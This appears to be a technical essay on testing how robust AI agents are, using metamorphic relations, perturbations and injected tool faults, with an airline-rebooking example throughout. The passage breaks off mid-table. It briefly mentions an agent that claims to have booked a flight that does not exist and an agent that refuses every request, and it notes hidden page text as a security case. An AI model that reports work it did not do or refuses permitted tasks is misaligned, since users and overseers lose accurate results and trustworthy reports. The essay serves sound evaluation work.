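# Testing the robustness of AI agents with metamorphic relations, perturbations and injected faults

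## What a robustness test for an agent is

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. That software, the harness, manages the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls, retries some failed calls and determines when a run stops. A robustness test runs the agent on a task, changes the request, the tools or the environment in a controlled way, runs the agent again and compares the results. The comparison shows how far the agent's success depends on conditions that will vary in real deployment, such as the wording of a request, the names of data fields, or whether a booking service answers every call.

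A robustness test for an agent tests both the model and its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agent evaluations in general. If a harness silently repeats a call that timed out, the timeout never reaches the model, and the same model may fail in a harness that doesn't retry. A robustness result therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested.

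### The parts of a test

A customer asks an airline's service agent to move reservation R from 12 June to 14 June and to charge the fare difference once. The agent has one tool that searches flights, one that reads a reservation, and one that updates a reservation and takes the payment.

This is a task instance, which consists of a request, a starting state of the environment, a set of tools and a check for success. The starting state is a database in which R is on 12 June and seats are for sale on 14 June. The trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the responses. The end state is the state of the environment when the agent stops, which for the airline means the contents of the database. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether the run succeeded. A good oracle for this task checks that R is now on 14 June, that the customer has paid the correct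 difference exactly once, and that nothing else in the database has changed.

The oracle checks the end state because the agent's own words are poor evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. The trajectory is also poor evidence, since an agent may search flights before or after it reads the reservation, and both orders can be correct.

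The setting comes from the airline tasks in Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. Its oracle compares the final database with a goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions don't specify the payment method, two correct runs can end in different databases, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they saw no such ambiguity left. They also acknowledge that a matching database may not be enough, because an agent could make the change without the confirmation that the airline's policy requires.

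An oracle can also mark a good result as a failure, and a robustness test that uses the oracle inherits its errors. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench where its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy, got the customer a better result, and was marked as failing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

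### Why a clean score is not enough

A clean run is a run on the unaltered task instance with no injected fault. Most benchmarks report the share of clean runs that succeed. Agents differ in how much their success rate drops when conditions change, so this figure alone does not show how well an agent will do under altered conditions.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, altering one source of information at a time: the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. On APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 without perturbations. With them, Hunyuan fell to 54.1 and Qwen to 36.4. The tie is only approximate because it rests on 25 tasks, and several of the paper's authors work at Tencent, which makes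 Hunyuan. Still, the perturbed scores rest on 300 runs per model, and a gap of almost 18 points is hard to explain by a slightly lucky unperturbed score. Robustness on one benchmark also did not guarantee robustness on the other. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but ranked in the middle on Toolathlon, which tests tool use across software applications.

The loss also depends on what the tester alters. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, mostly small open ones, with 22 types of perturbation, each tied to a bug report or a published study. Typos and paraphrases reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent, temporary tool errors by roughly 30 percent, and misleading information about the tools by roughly 40 percent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 commercial models and found nearly the reverse. Most of their models scored near the maximum under tool faults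 and format changes, while paraphrased instructions separated the strong models from the weak ones.

Better models may explain part of this disagreement, but the two groups also injected very different faults. Zhou and colleagues made the agent's first tool call fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20 percent of calls, and their published pseudocode then retries each faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent sees anything. At those rates, only about 2 percent of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent as failures. A claim that an agent is robust to faults therefore means little unless the tester specifies which faults were injected, how often, and how the harness handled them.

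Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy alone provides none of these. They add that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool.

### Where the methods come from

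The methods for testing agents descend from three older practices: metamorphic testing, perturbation tests of machine-learning models, and fault injection.

Metamorphic testing began as a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network of two-way links. Confirming that the returned path is the shortest is impractical, but a tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. The path may differ, but the distance must be the same. This required relation between the runs is called a metamorphic relation. If the distances differ, the tester knows the program has an error without knowing the right answer. If they match, the program may still have an error, since both distances may be wrong.

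Metamorphic testing suits language models because many of their tasks have no single correct output. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine the two. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states rather than output text. For example, two requests for the same meeting should leave the same meeting in the calendar, whatever the agent wrote or did to put it there.

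By then, machine learning researchers had been altering inputs for years. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) added rain, fog and blur to road images and checked whether neural networks for self-driving cars still steered in much the same way. They found thousands of errors in three top-performing networks from a public driving challenge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a similar method for text that they said was inspired by metamorphic testing. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that shouldn't affect the model's prediction, while its directional tests make changes that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. In tests on tweets addressed to airlines, replacing one place name with another changed the sentiment predicted by Google's commercial model in about 21 percent of cases.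 Adding a hostile sentence such as "You are lame" made the prediction noticeably more positive in about 35 percent.

Fault injection comes from computer systems engineering. An engineer makes a component fail on purpose, usually in an offline test environment, and watches whether the rest of the system copes. Netflix brought the practice into its live service with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned this into a general discipline of experiments on running systems. Netflix judged the health of its whole system in these experiments by how many users started a video each second. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, say this differs from older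 fault injection because it happens in production, where workloads are real and at full scale, but where a fault could also lose money or corrupt data, such as a customer's booking if the system is an airline agent.

Agents are harder to test this way because they can behave differently each time they run. If a program always returns the same output for the same input, one broken metamorphic relation proves an error. But an agent that fails once after a field is renamed might have failed without the change. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off the models' deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it, and outcomes still varied from run to run.

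### pass@1 and pass^k

Two measures describe success when outcomes vary. The first, pass@1, is the probability that a single run succeeds. The other, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all of k independent runs of a task succeed. If an agent succeeds on task *t* with probability $p_t$, then over *T* tasks

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

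Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, for work such as customer service, where each customer needs the agent to get it right. In 2024, gpt-4o solved about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25 percent.

The true probabilities are unknown, so a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the *c* successes. The unbiased estimates for one task, which the tester then averages over tasks, are

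$$\widehat{\text{pass@1}} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the agent moves reservation R correctly in 6 of 8 runs. The estimate of pass@1 is 0.75, and the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36. Cubing 0.75 gives 0.42, which would be right if 0.75 were the true probability, but cubing an estimate from a handful of runs gives a result that is too high on average.

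A benchmark's average pass@1 does not determine its pass^k either. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each of two tasks has a pass^3 of 0.42. An agent that always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on the other has the same average pass@1 of 0.75, but a pass^3 of 0.56.

A low pass^k on clean runs shows that the agent is erratic even when nothing is altered. Testing robustness requires comparing the same measure under clean and altered conditions. The distinction between consistency and robustness is slightly less clear in τ-bench, where the simulated customer words things differently on every run, so pass^k already includes some variation in phrasing.

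### Three kinds of change

Before running anything, the tester has to know what a change does to the right answer.

After a meaning-preserving change, the same result is still correct and the agent still has access to the same information. Suppose the tool that reads reservation R returns its JSON fields (the labelled items in its response) in a different order. The agent can do what it did before, and the end state should again be R on 14 June with one charge. Rabanser and colleagues go further in their airline tests by renaming fields, writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM and wrapping the response in an extra layer. An agent that doesn't rely on the format can still find all the facts in the response.

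Other changes keep the correct end state but force the agent to reach it differently. For example, the airline's usual booking route may be down while a backup route accepts the same update. The trajectory that worked on the clean run now fails, so the agent has to notice the failure and switch to the backup. A timeout is harder to handle because the update may have gone through before the connection dropped. An agent that repeats the call without first reading the reservation can then charge the customer twice. An oracle that checks only the travel date would pass that run despite the double charge.

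A task-changing edit alters what counts as correct. If the edit changes the customer's requested date from 14 June to 15 June, an agent that books 14 June has failed, and an oracle still set to 14 June will mark the right answer wrong. Like the directional tests in CheckList, such edits are useful because they expose an agent that ignores part of the request, but they need a new oracle, and their results do not belong in a robustness score.

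An edit can easily change the correct outcome by accident. Making R a basic economy ticket in the database leaves the customer's message the same, but τ-bench's airline policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the agent should now refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. Edits that remove information are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues delete a needed fact and count the task as intact if the agent can recover the fact by asking the simulated user. By that rule, removing "14 June" from the customer's message changes only the agent's path if the customer is there to answer, but leaves the agent guessing the date if not.

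These distinctions set the order of the work. The tester first chooses changes and faults that the deployed agent is likely to meet, and writes down what each should leave the same in the end state. The tester then builds the altered tasks, often from an existing benchmark, and checks that each is still the same task and that some permitted course of action still solves it. Testing faults in tools and messages also requires a program to inject them and a log of what the agent saw. Once the agent performs well offline, the tester can inject faults into a staging copy of the service and, with tight limits, into production, and can use a program to search for failing conditions that nobody thought of. The tester then repeats clean runs to measure how much of any loss is due to chance. Only then can the tester report a robustness figure alongside accuracy and compare it with failures in deployment.

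## Choosing which changes and faults to test

Almost anything around an agent can change, so a test list has to leave most of it out. For the airline agent's tool faults alone, combining three tools, six kinds of fault and three patterns of persistence (lasting, one-time and intermittent) gives 54 conditions. Letting each fault begin at either an early or a late call makes 108, and testing those in pairs adds 5,778 more. Each condition needs repeated runs, and the count excludes other changes, such as reworded requests and renamed fields.

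Engineers met the same problem in operating systems. Linux has more than 300 system calls, which programs use for tasks such as opening a file or sending data, and over 100 error codes. In *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) narrowed the possibilities by injecting only errors that they had first seen occur naturally. They monitored an email server and a file downloader under a production workload and recorded 84 million failed calls, which involved only 23 different system calls. From these they built 32 error models for one program and 33 for the other, and the experiments still exposed weaknesses in how both programs handle errors.

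Someone testing an agent can start the same way, with the tool calls that fail in practice. But logs show only what has already happened, so the tester also needs other sources.

### Where the entries come from

**Production traces** record both successful and failed calls, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes an agent platform for building recommender systems, reports that 78.6 percent of 1,624 tool calls over 78 days succeeded. The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. About 83 of the unsuccessful calls returned a "waiting" status, which was the correct answer at the time. Excluding them lowers the rate from 21.4 to about 16.3 percent.

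Traces also mix faults in the tools with mistakes by the agent. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, bad commands or scripts caused 53.3 percent of failed shell calls, while every failed call to a messaging or application-state tool came from a runtime error in the tool. A tester should inject the runtime errors but not the bad commands, which are the agent's own mistakes and so part of the behaviour under test. Using one generic fault for every tool is also a poor choice, because the tools fail in different ways.

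**Incident records** also show the consequences of a failure, and public bug reports can substitute for them when a service is new. However, many bug reports describe faults that a running agent would never encounter. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classified 407 bug reports about MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools to agents through an open standard. More than half of the faults concerned the server's settings or its connection to the host application. Many of these, such as a missing software library or a wrong file path, stop the server before a task begins.

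The number of bug reports about a fault is also an imperfect guide to how often people meet it in practice. Taraghi and colleagues found 63 reports about calling and executing tools but only 18 about handling the responses. Yet more of the practitioners they surveyed had met response faults (67 percent) than execution faults (53 percent). Across all 29 fault types, report counts and survey percentages had a rank correlation of 0.59, so bug reports are informative but miss some common problems.

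**API changelogs** list changes, such as a renamed field, a dropped parameter or a new tool description, before the agent encounters them. Testers can use these changes as perturbations that are certain to occur and will last.

**Hazard analysis** works backwards from an outcome that the operator can't accept. For the airline, one such outcome is a double charge, which can happen when an update is repeated after a timeout. That sequence belongs on the list even if the logs contain no example of it, because frequency is a weak guide to harm. In the survey by Taraghi and colleagues, the correlation between how many practitioners had met a fault type and how severe they judged it was only 0.37.

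Some harmful faults also leave little trace. For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) read 833 bug reports by hand and found servers that returned a well-formed success message even though the operation had gone wrong. Testers who only count error messages in the log would treat such a call as a success.

### Turning an entry into a test

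"The update tool times out" is not yet a test. The tester still has to make six choices.

The *target* is the tool, message or document to alter, and the *type* is what happens to it. The AgentPerturb benchmark organises its edits in a grid of targets and types.

*Persistence* is how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it, a transient fault passes without repair, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. Each calls for different behaviour from the agent, which should, for example, retry after a transient fault but not after a permanent one.

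*Position* is the point in the run where the fault occurs. In their benchmark AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues always inject the fault at the first tool call, so that every model encounters it at the same step. This allows a clean comparison of error types. But the airline agent's first call is normally a search or a read, so a test list built on this rule would never interrupt a payment.

*Intensity* is how strong or how frequent the fault is. Zhang and colleagues set it from the natural error rate, the number of failed calls divided by all calls to the same system call in a short interval. They have three rules:

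- If the error is very rare, inject it at a fixed low rate, such as 1 percent.
- If the rate fluctuates widely, inject at the highest rate observed.
- If the rate is steady, multiply it by a fixed factor, up to a limit of 100 percent.

Suppose the airline's reservation reader fails once in 100,000 calls, its update tool fails on 0.1 to 6 percent of calls, depending on the hour, and its search tool fails on a steady 2 percent. With a factor of five, the rules give 1 percent for the reader, 6 percent for the update tool and 10 percent for search.

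These rates suit a program that makes millions of calls. An agent that reads the reservation once per run would meet the fault in the reader in about one run in a hundred, and the other 99 runs would not test how the agent handles it. For an agent, it is usually better to force the fault at a chosen call and record the natural rate, which is needed to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

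The last choice is which faults to *combine*. Most pairs are too unlikely to be worth testing, but faults with a common cause occur together. For example, an overloaded booking server may drop the reply to an update and then reject the read request that would have shown whether the update went through.

### A list of documented failures

AgentRobustBench bases each of its 22 perturbation types on bug reports. Four types reword or misspell the text that the agent reads, six add a confusingly similar tool, six make tool names or descriptions misleading about cost or speed, and six replace the first tool response with an error. Zhou and colleagues rechecked each report to confirm that it matched the perturbation type based on it.

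The check led them to replace two of the reports they had cited. They had used one as evidence that rewording a tool's description changes which tool an agent picks, but it described a bug in a scoring program. One report they kept describes a fault in τ-bench's own airline tools, where the description of the tool that searches for one-stop flights says "direct flights".

However, five of the 22 types are variants of a duplicated tool name, all based on a single report in which two servers registered the same name and the agent software hung. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that four types have no exactly matching report.

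More seriously, some of the faults that the benchmark injects differ from the reports they are based on. The timeout type comes from a report about a client with no default time limit, which left agents waiting forever, but the benchmark returns a sentence stating that the tool timed out. The authentication type comes from a missing header that caused a silent failure, and the malformed-response type from a tool call that vanished without notice. For both, the benchmark returns a clear message naming the problem. Fixed messages make the runs repeatable, but they test how a model responds to an error it can read about, not whether an agent notices that something is wrong, which was the difficulty in the original reports.

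A verified report shows that a failure has happened at least once, but not how often it happens. AgentRobustBench's overall score doesn't account for frequency either, because it weights each type by its number of test samples. A low score therefore identifies weaknesses worth investigating, but an airline can't use it to estimate how many of its customers would be affected.

### A profile estimated from bug reports

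Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing proportions in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Their tool, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its MCP servers and injects faults according to a fault profile, which lists each fault with its probability and duration.

To build the profile, they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers from two registries in September 2025. They took up to 200 recent issues and code changes from each repository and joined related items into 103,166 discussion threads. They then removed duplicates, build problems, threads in other languages and other unsuitable material, which left 57,240 threads. The language model GPT-4o labelled each thread with the type of failure and its persistence. Two researchers labelled 117 of the threads by hand, with high agreement on the type (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where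 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give) and somewhat lower agreement on persistence (0.80).

The probabilities in the profile come from only 13,824 of the 57,240 threads. The model labelled 42,411 threads as describing no failure, and about a thousand more were too unclear to use. Each fault's probability is its share of the remaining threads. For example, 9,075 threads described a permanent explicit error, so that fault has a probability of 9,075/13,824, or 65.6 percent.

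The injector has six fault operators. The shares below add up the three kinds of persistence for each.

| Fault operator | What the injector does | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words in the response | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never answers | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns data of the wrong type | 4.0% |
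| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before answering | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Of the faults in the profile, 91.3 percent are permanent, 8.0 percent intermittent and 0.75 percent transient. Only these proportions come from the data. Iannillo and colleagues chose the length of the delay and the amount of corrupted text, because bug reports rarely give such details. The operators also leave out renamed fields and truncated responses, both of which an airline agent could easily encounter.

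At the first tool call of a run, the injector draws one fault from the profile, and the fault's persistence schedule determines which calls it affects. A permanent fault affects that call and every later one. A transient fault affects one call, after which the injector draws again. An intermittent fault stays active for about four calls on average and affects each of them with a probability of at most 10 percent.

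That last probability has a weak basis. Iannillo and colleagues derived it from the ratio of intermittent to permanent reports, which for explicit errors gives 0.3 × 669/9,075, or about 2 percent per call. But the ratio measures how many reports concern intermittent faults, not how often such a fault takes effect while it is present. The median faulted run in the experiment made only two tool calls, so intermittent faults took effect six times in total.

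### The 1,350-run experiment

Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They tested each model in three harnesses: MCP-Bench's own planning loop, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain. They ran each combination of task, model and harness three times without the injector, three times with the injector on but passing everything through unchanged, and three times with the fault profile, for a total of 1,350 runs. The pass-through runs showed no significant effect of the injector itself. Another language model scored each completed run out of 10.

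Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, a fall of 60 percent. Runs that crashed or timed out scored zero, but they explain little of the fall, because the score still dropped 57 percent among tasks that finished both with and without faults. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The harnesses differed somewhat, and LangChain lost the least, but Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

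In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault profile, no fault occurred. In 26 of these, the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never triggered, and in the other 29 the agent never called a tool. Excluding all 55 increases the fall to 67 percent, but it also discards the runs in which agents skipped their tools, which the test ought to catch. In one of those runs, the agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task, although the judge marked it down heavily for its use of tools.

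### What the fall in score measures

Iannillo and colleagues say they calibrated their profile to the incidents that people report, and they call it a stress profile. The 60 percent is not an estimate of the loss to expect in deployment, for three reasons.

People mostly report faults that persist, and seldom file a bug about a booking call that fails once and works on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In the profile's defence they cite a study of 520 software faults from NASA missions, 61.4 percent of which were consistently reproducible, but that is still far below 91 percent. Some of the threads may also describe faults that no agent would meet. When Owotogbe and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, sampled 100 candidate bug reports from a subset of the same repositories, 80 were ordinary programming problems unrelated to MCP. They had selected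 their candidates differently, so the 80 percent doesn't carry over to the profile, but it does show that these repositories contain many irrelevant reports.

The profile also gives only shares of reported failures, such as 71 percent for explicit errors, so tools could fail on one call in ten or one in ten thousand. In the experiment, 88 percent of the runs with the profile met a fault, and in nearly all of these the fault occurred on every call. Failures are much rarer in ordinary tool use. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, between 0.3 and 11 percent of tool calls failed depending on the kind of tool, and the agents recovered from most of these errors within the same run. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of tool errors in the tasks its agent completed and the tasks it failed, so these errors probably didn't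 decide the outcome. Both papers' figures include the agents' own mistakes, so the rate of true tool faults is even lower.

The most damaging problem is that every fault in the profile applies to all tools at once. A permanent explicit error or a permanent silent drop therefore disables every tool from the first call to the last, so an agent that meets either one can't get any information from its tools, however well it behaves. These two faults make up about 73 percent of the profile. In MCP-Bench's planning loop, agents responded to 68 percent of failures by trying a different tool, which is often sensible, but here the other tool was usually broken as well.

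Iannillo and colleagues did not check whether each task could still be solved under its fault, and they did not test a condition in which one tool failed permanently while the others worked. The scoring is also a problem. One agent told the user that the map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach. This is about the best response possible, but it scored zero on every measure.

So the 60 percent combines losses on tasks that no agent could have finished with its tools and losses on tasks that a better agent would have finished, and the experiment gives no way to separate them. This also limits the finding about model size. If most faults make recovery impossible, a more capable model has little chance to do better. Transient and intermittent faults together accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether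 larger models recover better from a brief timeout.

The profile is still useful as a catalogue of fault types and as a test of how an agent behaves during a complete outage. A list of faults meant to measure recovery should affect one target at a time, favour short faults and leave the agent a way to complete the task.

### A test list for the airline agent

Each entry in the list below shows how a source leads to a test for the request to move reservation R from 12 June to 14 June. The details of the airline's records are invented.

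| # | Change or fault | Target and position | Persistence and intensity | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reworded request with the same dates and reservation | Customer's first message | Whole run; one light and one heavy rewording | Chat transcripts show wide variation |
| 2 | Renamed and reordered fields | Every response from the reservation reader | Permanent | Changelog for the next API version |
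| 3 | "Too many requests" error | First flight search | Transient | Logs show a steady 2% failure rate |
| 4 | Slow response | First flight search | Transient; half the harness's time limit | Logs show delays at busy hours |
| 5 | Read error | First and third reads of the reservation | Intermittent | Incident record of an unstable connection |
| 6 | Timeout before the update takes effect | First update | Transient | Logs show up to 6% at peak hours |
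| 7 | Timeout after the update and payment go through | First update | Transient | Hazard analysis: double charge |
| 8 | Success message, but no update or payment | First update | Transient | Bug reports of false success |
| 9 | Fault 7, followed by a read error | First update and the next read | Both transient | Common cause: an overloaded server |
| 10 | Update tool down, with a backup booking tool available | Every update through the main tool | Permanent | Incident record of a past outage |

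Entries 6 and 7 belong together because the agent receives the same timeout message in both. In entry 6, R is still on 12 June, while in entry 7 it has already moved and the customer has paid. An agent that always retries passes entry 6 but charges the customer twice in entry 7, while one that never retries avoids the double charge but leaves the customer on the wrong day in entry 6. Only an agent that reads the reservation before acting can pass both. Entry 9 makes that read fail once to test whether the agent tries it again or guesses.

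Some plausible entries are missing on purpose. A complete outage of all three tools leaves no way to move the reservation, so the right result is an unchanged booking, no charge and an honest message to the customer. This case is worth testing, but it needs its own oracle and a separate score. The mislabelled search tool from τ-bench belongs with a different request, where the customer insists on a direct flight. A missing software library would stop the booking server from starting, and an ordinary deployment check will find that with less effort than an agent test.

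The list has 11 conditions, counting both rewordings in entry 1. Running each condition eight times takes 88 runs, plus the clean runs for comparison. The tester should record the observed failure rate beside each entry that has one and leave it blank for entries 7 and 9, which come from reasoning about harm and have no rate yet.

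## Writing metamorphic relations over the environment's state

Each entry in the airline's test list specifies something to change, but the tester also needs a rule for judging the result. Metamorphic relations are such rules. For example, if the reservation reader returns its fields under new names, the agent should still make the same changes to the database.

### The formal definition

Let $f: X \to Y$ be the function that a system should compute. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a subset

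$$R \subset X^n \times Y^n, \qquad n \ge 2$$

which contains the combinations of *n* inputs and *n* outputs that a correct system could produce. The tester starts with one or more source inputs and constructs the others, the follow-up inputs, from them.

Most relations fit a simpler form. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication from an input relation to an output relation:

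$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

In the shortest-path example, $R_i$ is true if the second query swaps the endpoints of the first, and $R_o$ is true if the two distances are equal. A violation is a group of runs for which $R_i$ is true and $R_o$ is false. If $R_i$ is false because the tester's edit went wrong, a false $R_o$ shows nothing about the system.

Some relations need more than two runs. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight before noon in the first run, the cheapest from noon onwards in the second, and the cheapest at any time that day in the third. The third price must be the lower of the first two, $p_3 = \min(p_1, p_2)$.

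For an agent, the inputs are task instances and the outputs are end states. *ReliabilityBench* writes the relation as a pair (φ, ψ), where φ transforms the task and ψ specifies how the end states must relate. Its φ rewrites only the request. Renamed fields and shifted calendars also require edits to the tools or the starting state, so φ should act on the whole task instance τ:

$$\tau' = \varphi(\tau), \qquad \psi\big((S_0, S_f),\ (S_0', S_f')\big)\ \text{must be true}$$

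$S_0$ and $S_f$ are the starting and end states of the clean run, and $S_0'$ and $S_f'$ are those of the altered run. ψ needs the starting states because φ may have changed the database before the agent acted.

In most of ReliabilityBench's relations, ψ requires only that both runs pass the goal check or both fail it. This is weaker than comparing the states, because a goal check that covers only the travel date would miss a double charge.

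### Why end states

A relation could instead compare what the agent wrote or which tools it called. Both alternatives cause trouble.

An agent can describe the same booking in many ways, so comparing its descriptions requires a measure of whether they mean the same thing. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) used such a measure to test seven open models on 19 science and mathematics problems. The study is about "reasoning agents", but the models only wrote out solutions and had no environment to change. Each model answered eight versions of each problem once: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one with an academic framing, one with a business framing, and one with an added contrast to a different scenario. The researchers converted each answer and a reference solution into embeddings, lists of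 numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored the answer by how similar the two embeddings were. They called a result stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

Qwen3-30B was the most stable model, at 79.6 percent. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that robustness falls as models get larger within a family, but their figures show this clearly only for Qwen3, whose larger model reached 69.7 percent. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was much more stable than the smaller one (64.5 against 27.0 percent), and its scores moved less on average. In the Hermes family, the model with the higher stability percentage had scores that moved more on average. The percentages match 152 answers per model, or 19 problems in all eight versions, so they seem to include the contrast version. The researchers describe that version as a control because it does not strictly preserve meaning.

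Even with more problems and repeated runs, a similarity score would work poorly for the airline. "I moved your flight to 14 June" and "I moved your flight to 15 June" are almost the same sentence, but only one gives the right date.

Experiments by Cho and colleagues show that exact comparison can prevent false alarms. When models answered questions in free text, 31 percent of the false alarms arose because the similarity measure failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. When models chose one of three fixed labels, the comparison caused no false alarms. Database rows are more like fixed labels than free text, so exact comparison should help there too.

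Tool calls are easier to compare exactly, but as Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) point out in *Agent-Diff*, several sequences can be correct, and a matching sequence does not guarantee that the intended change took place. The agent's path can also vary widely without affecting the result. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) ran the coding agent Codex ten times on one altered task. All ten runs got the same score, but their token use ranged from 1.7 million to 19.1 million.

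Benchmarks for business and desktop software already compare states in detail. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business cases in which the test program compares the final database with an expected one and reports duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate old desktop programs through the screen. For its patient-record tasks, it compares database snapshots from before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. Both benchmarks compare a run with an expected result, but the same method can compare two runs.

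The customer's confirmation and the price she was told still need a separate check on the messages.

### A catalogue of relations

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers on software that processes language. The most common output relation is equality, followed by difference. A database allows more precise relations, because the tester can calculate how dates, prices and sets of records should change.

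| Relation | Change to the airline task (φ) | Requirement for the end states (ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Return the flight records in another order, or give R a new identifier everywhere | The same changes to the database, after undoing any renaming |
| Predicted change | Move every date a week later, in the request, the database and the system clock | The same changes, with every date a week later |
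| Monotonic relation | Add a dearer flight on 14 June when the customer wants the cheapest | The same flight and the same charge |
| Subset | Replace "cancel my June trips" with "cancel my June trips to Rome" | The second run cancels no trip that the first run kept |
| Required difference | Ask for 15 June instead of 14 June | A different end state |

Shifting the dates by a week, rather than a day, keeps every flight on the same weekday, so a weekly timetable remains valid.

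A monotonic relation fixes the direction in which a quantity may move. Adding a flight with price *x* to a set of flights with prices *P* can lower the cheapest price or leave it alone, but can't raise it:

$$\min(P \cup \{x\}) \le \min(P)$$

If the new flight costs more than the cheapest one, the two sides are equal and the agent should book the same flight as before.

Subset relations are also useful for testing programs that turn questions into database queries. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that rewrites a question and then checks whether the new query returns the same records, a subset or a superset.

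Their survey also covers relations for agents on the web and in simulated rooms. ASSURE, a framework for testing AI browser extensions, includes relations about security boundaries, such as when hidden text on a page changes. NoD-DGMT tests agents that plan physical actions. It changes the scene and reports a violation if the agent then finds a more efficient plan than its original one. The violation shows that the original plan was wasteful, even if the agent completed both tasks. An airline could compare prices in the same way. If a reworded request for the cheapest flight leads to a lower charge, the agent overcharged the customer in the clean run.

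Requiring only that two end states differ catches an agent that does nothing, which the other relations in the table miss. An agent that refuses every request leaves both databases unchanged, which satisfies the invariance relation. It also satisfies the predicted-change relation, because shifting an empty list of changes by a week still gives an empty list.

Reordering records, renaming identifiers and adding a more expensive flight are the only changes in the table that preserve the task's meaning and so count towards a robustness score.

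### A worked database comparison

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move reservation R. To create the altered task, the tester changes R's identifier to K in both the database and the customer's message, renames the `date` column `departure_day`, and reverses the order of the flight records. The relation is invariance, meaning that the agent should make the same changes in both runs, apart from the new names.

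The tester copies every table before each run and again when the agent stops. The next step, which follows the method in Agent-Diff, is to match rows by primary key (the column that uniquely identifies a row) and list the rows that the run added, deleted or modified. Suppose the lists look like this:

| Table | Clean run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
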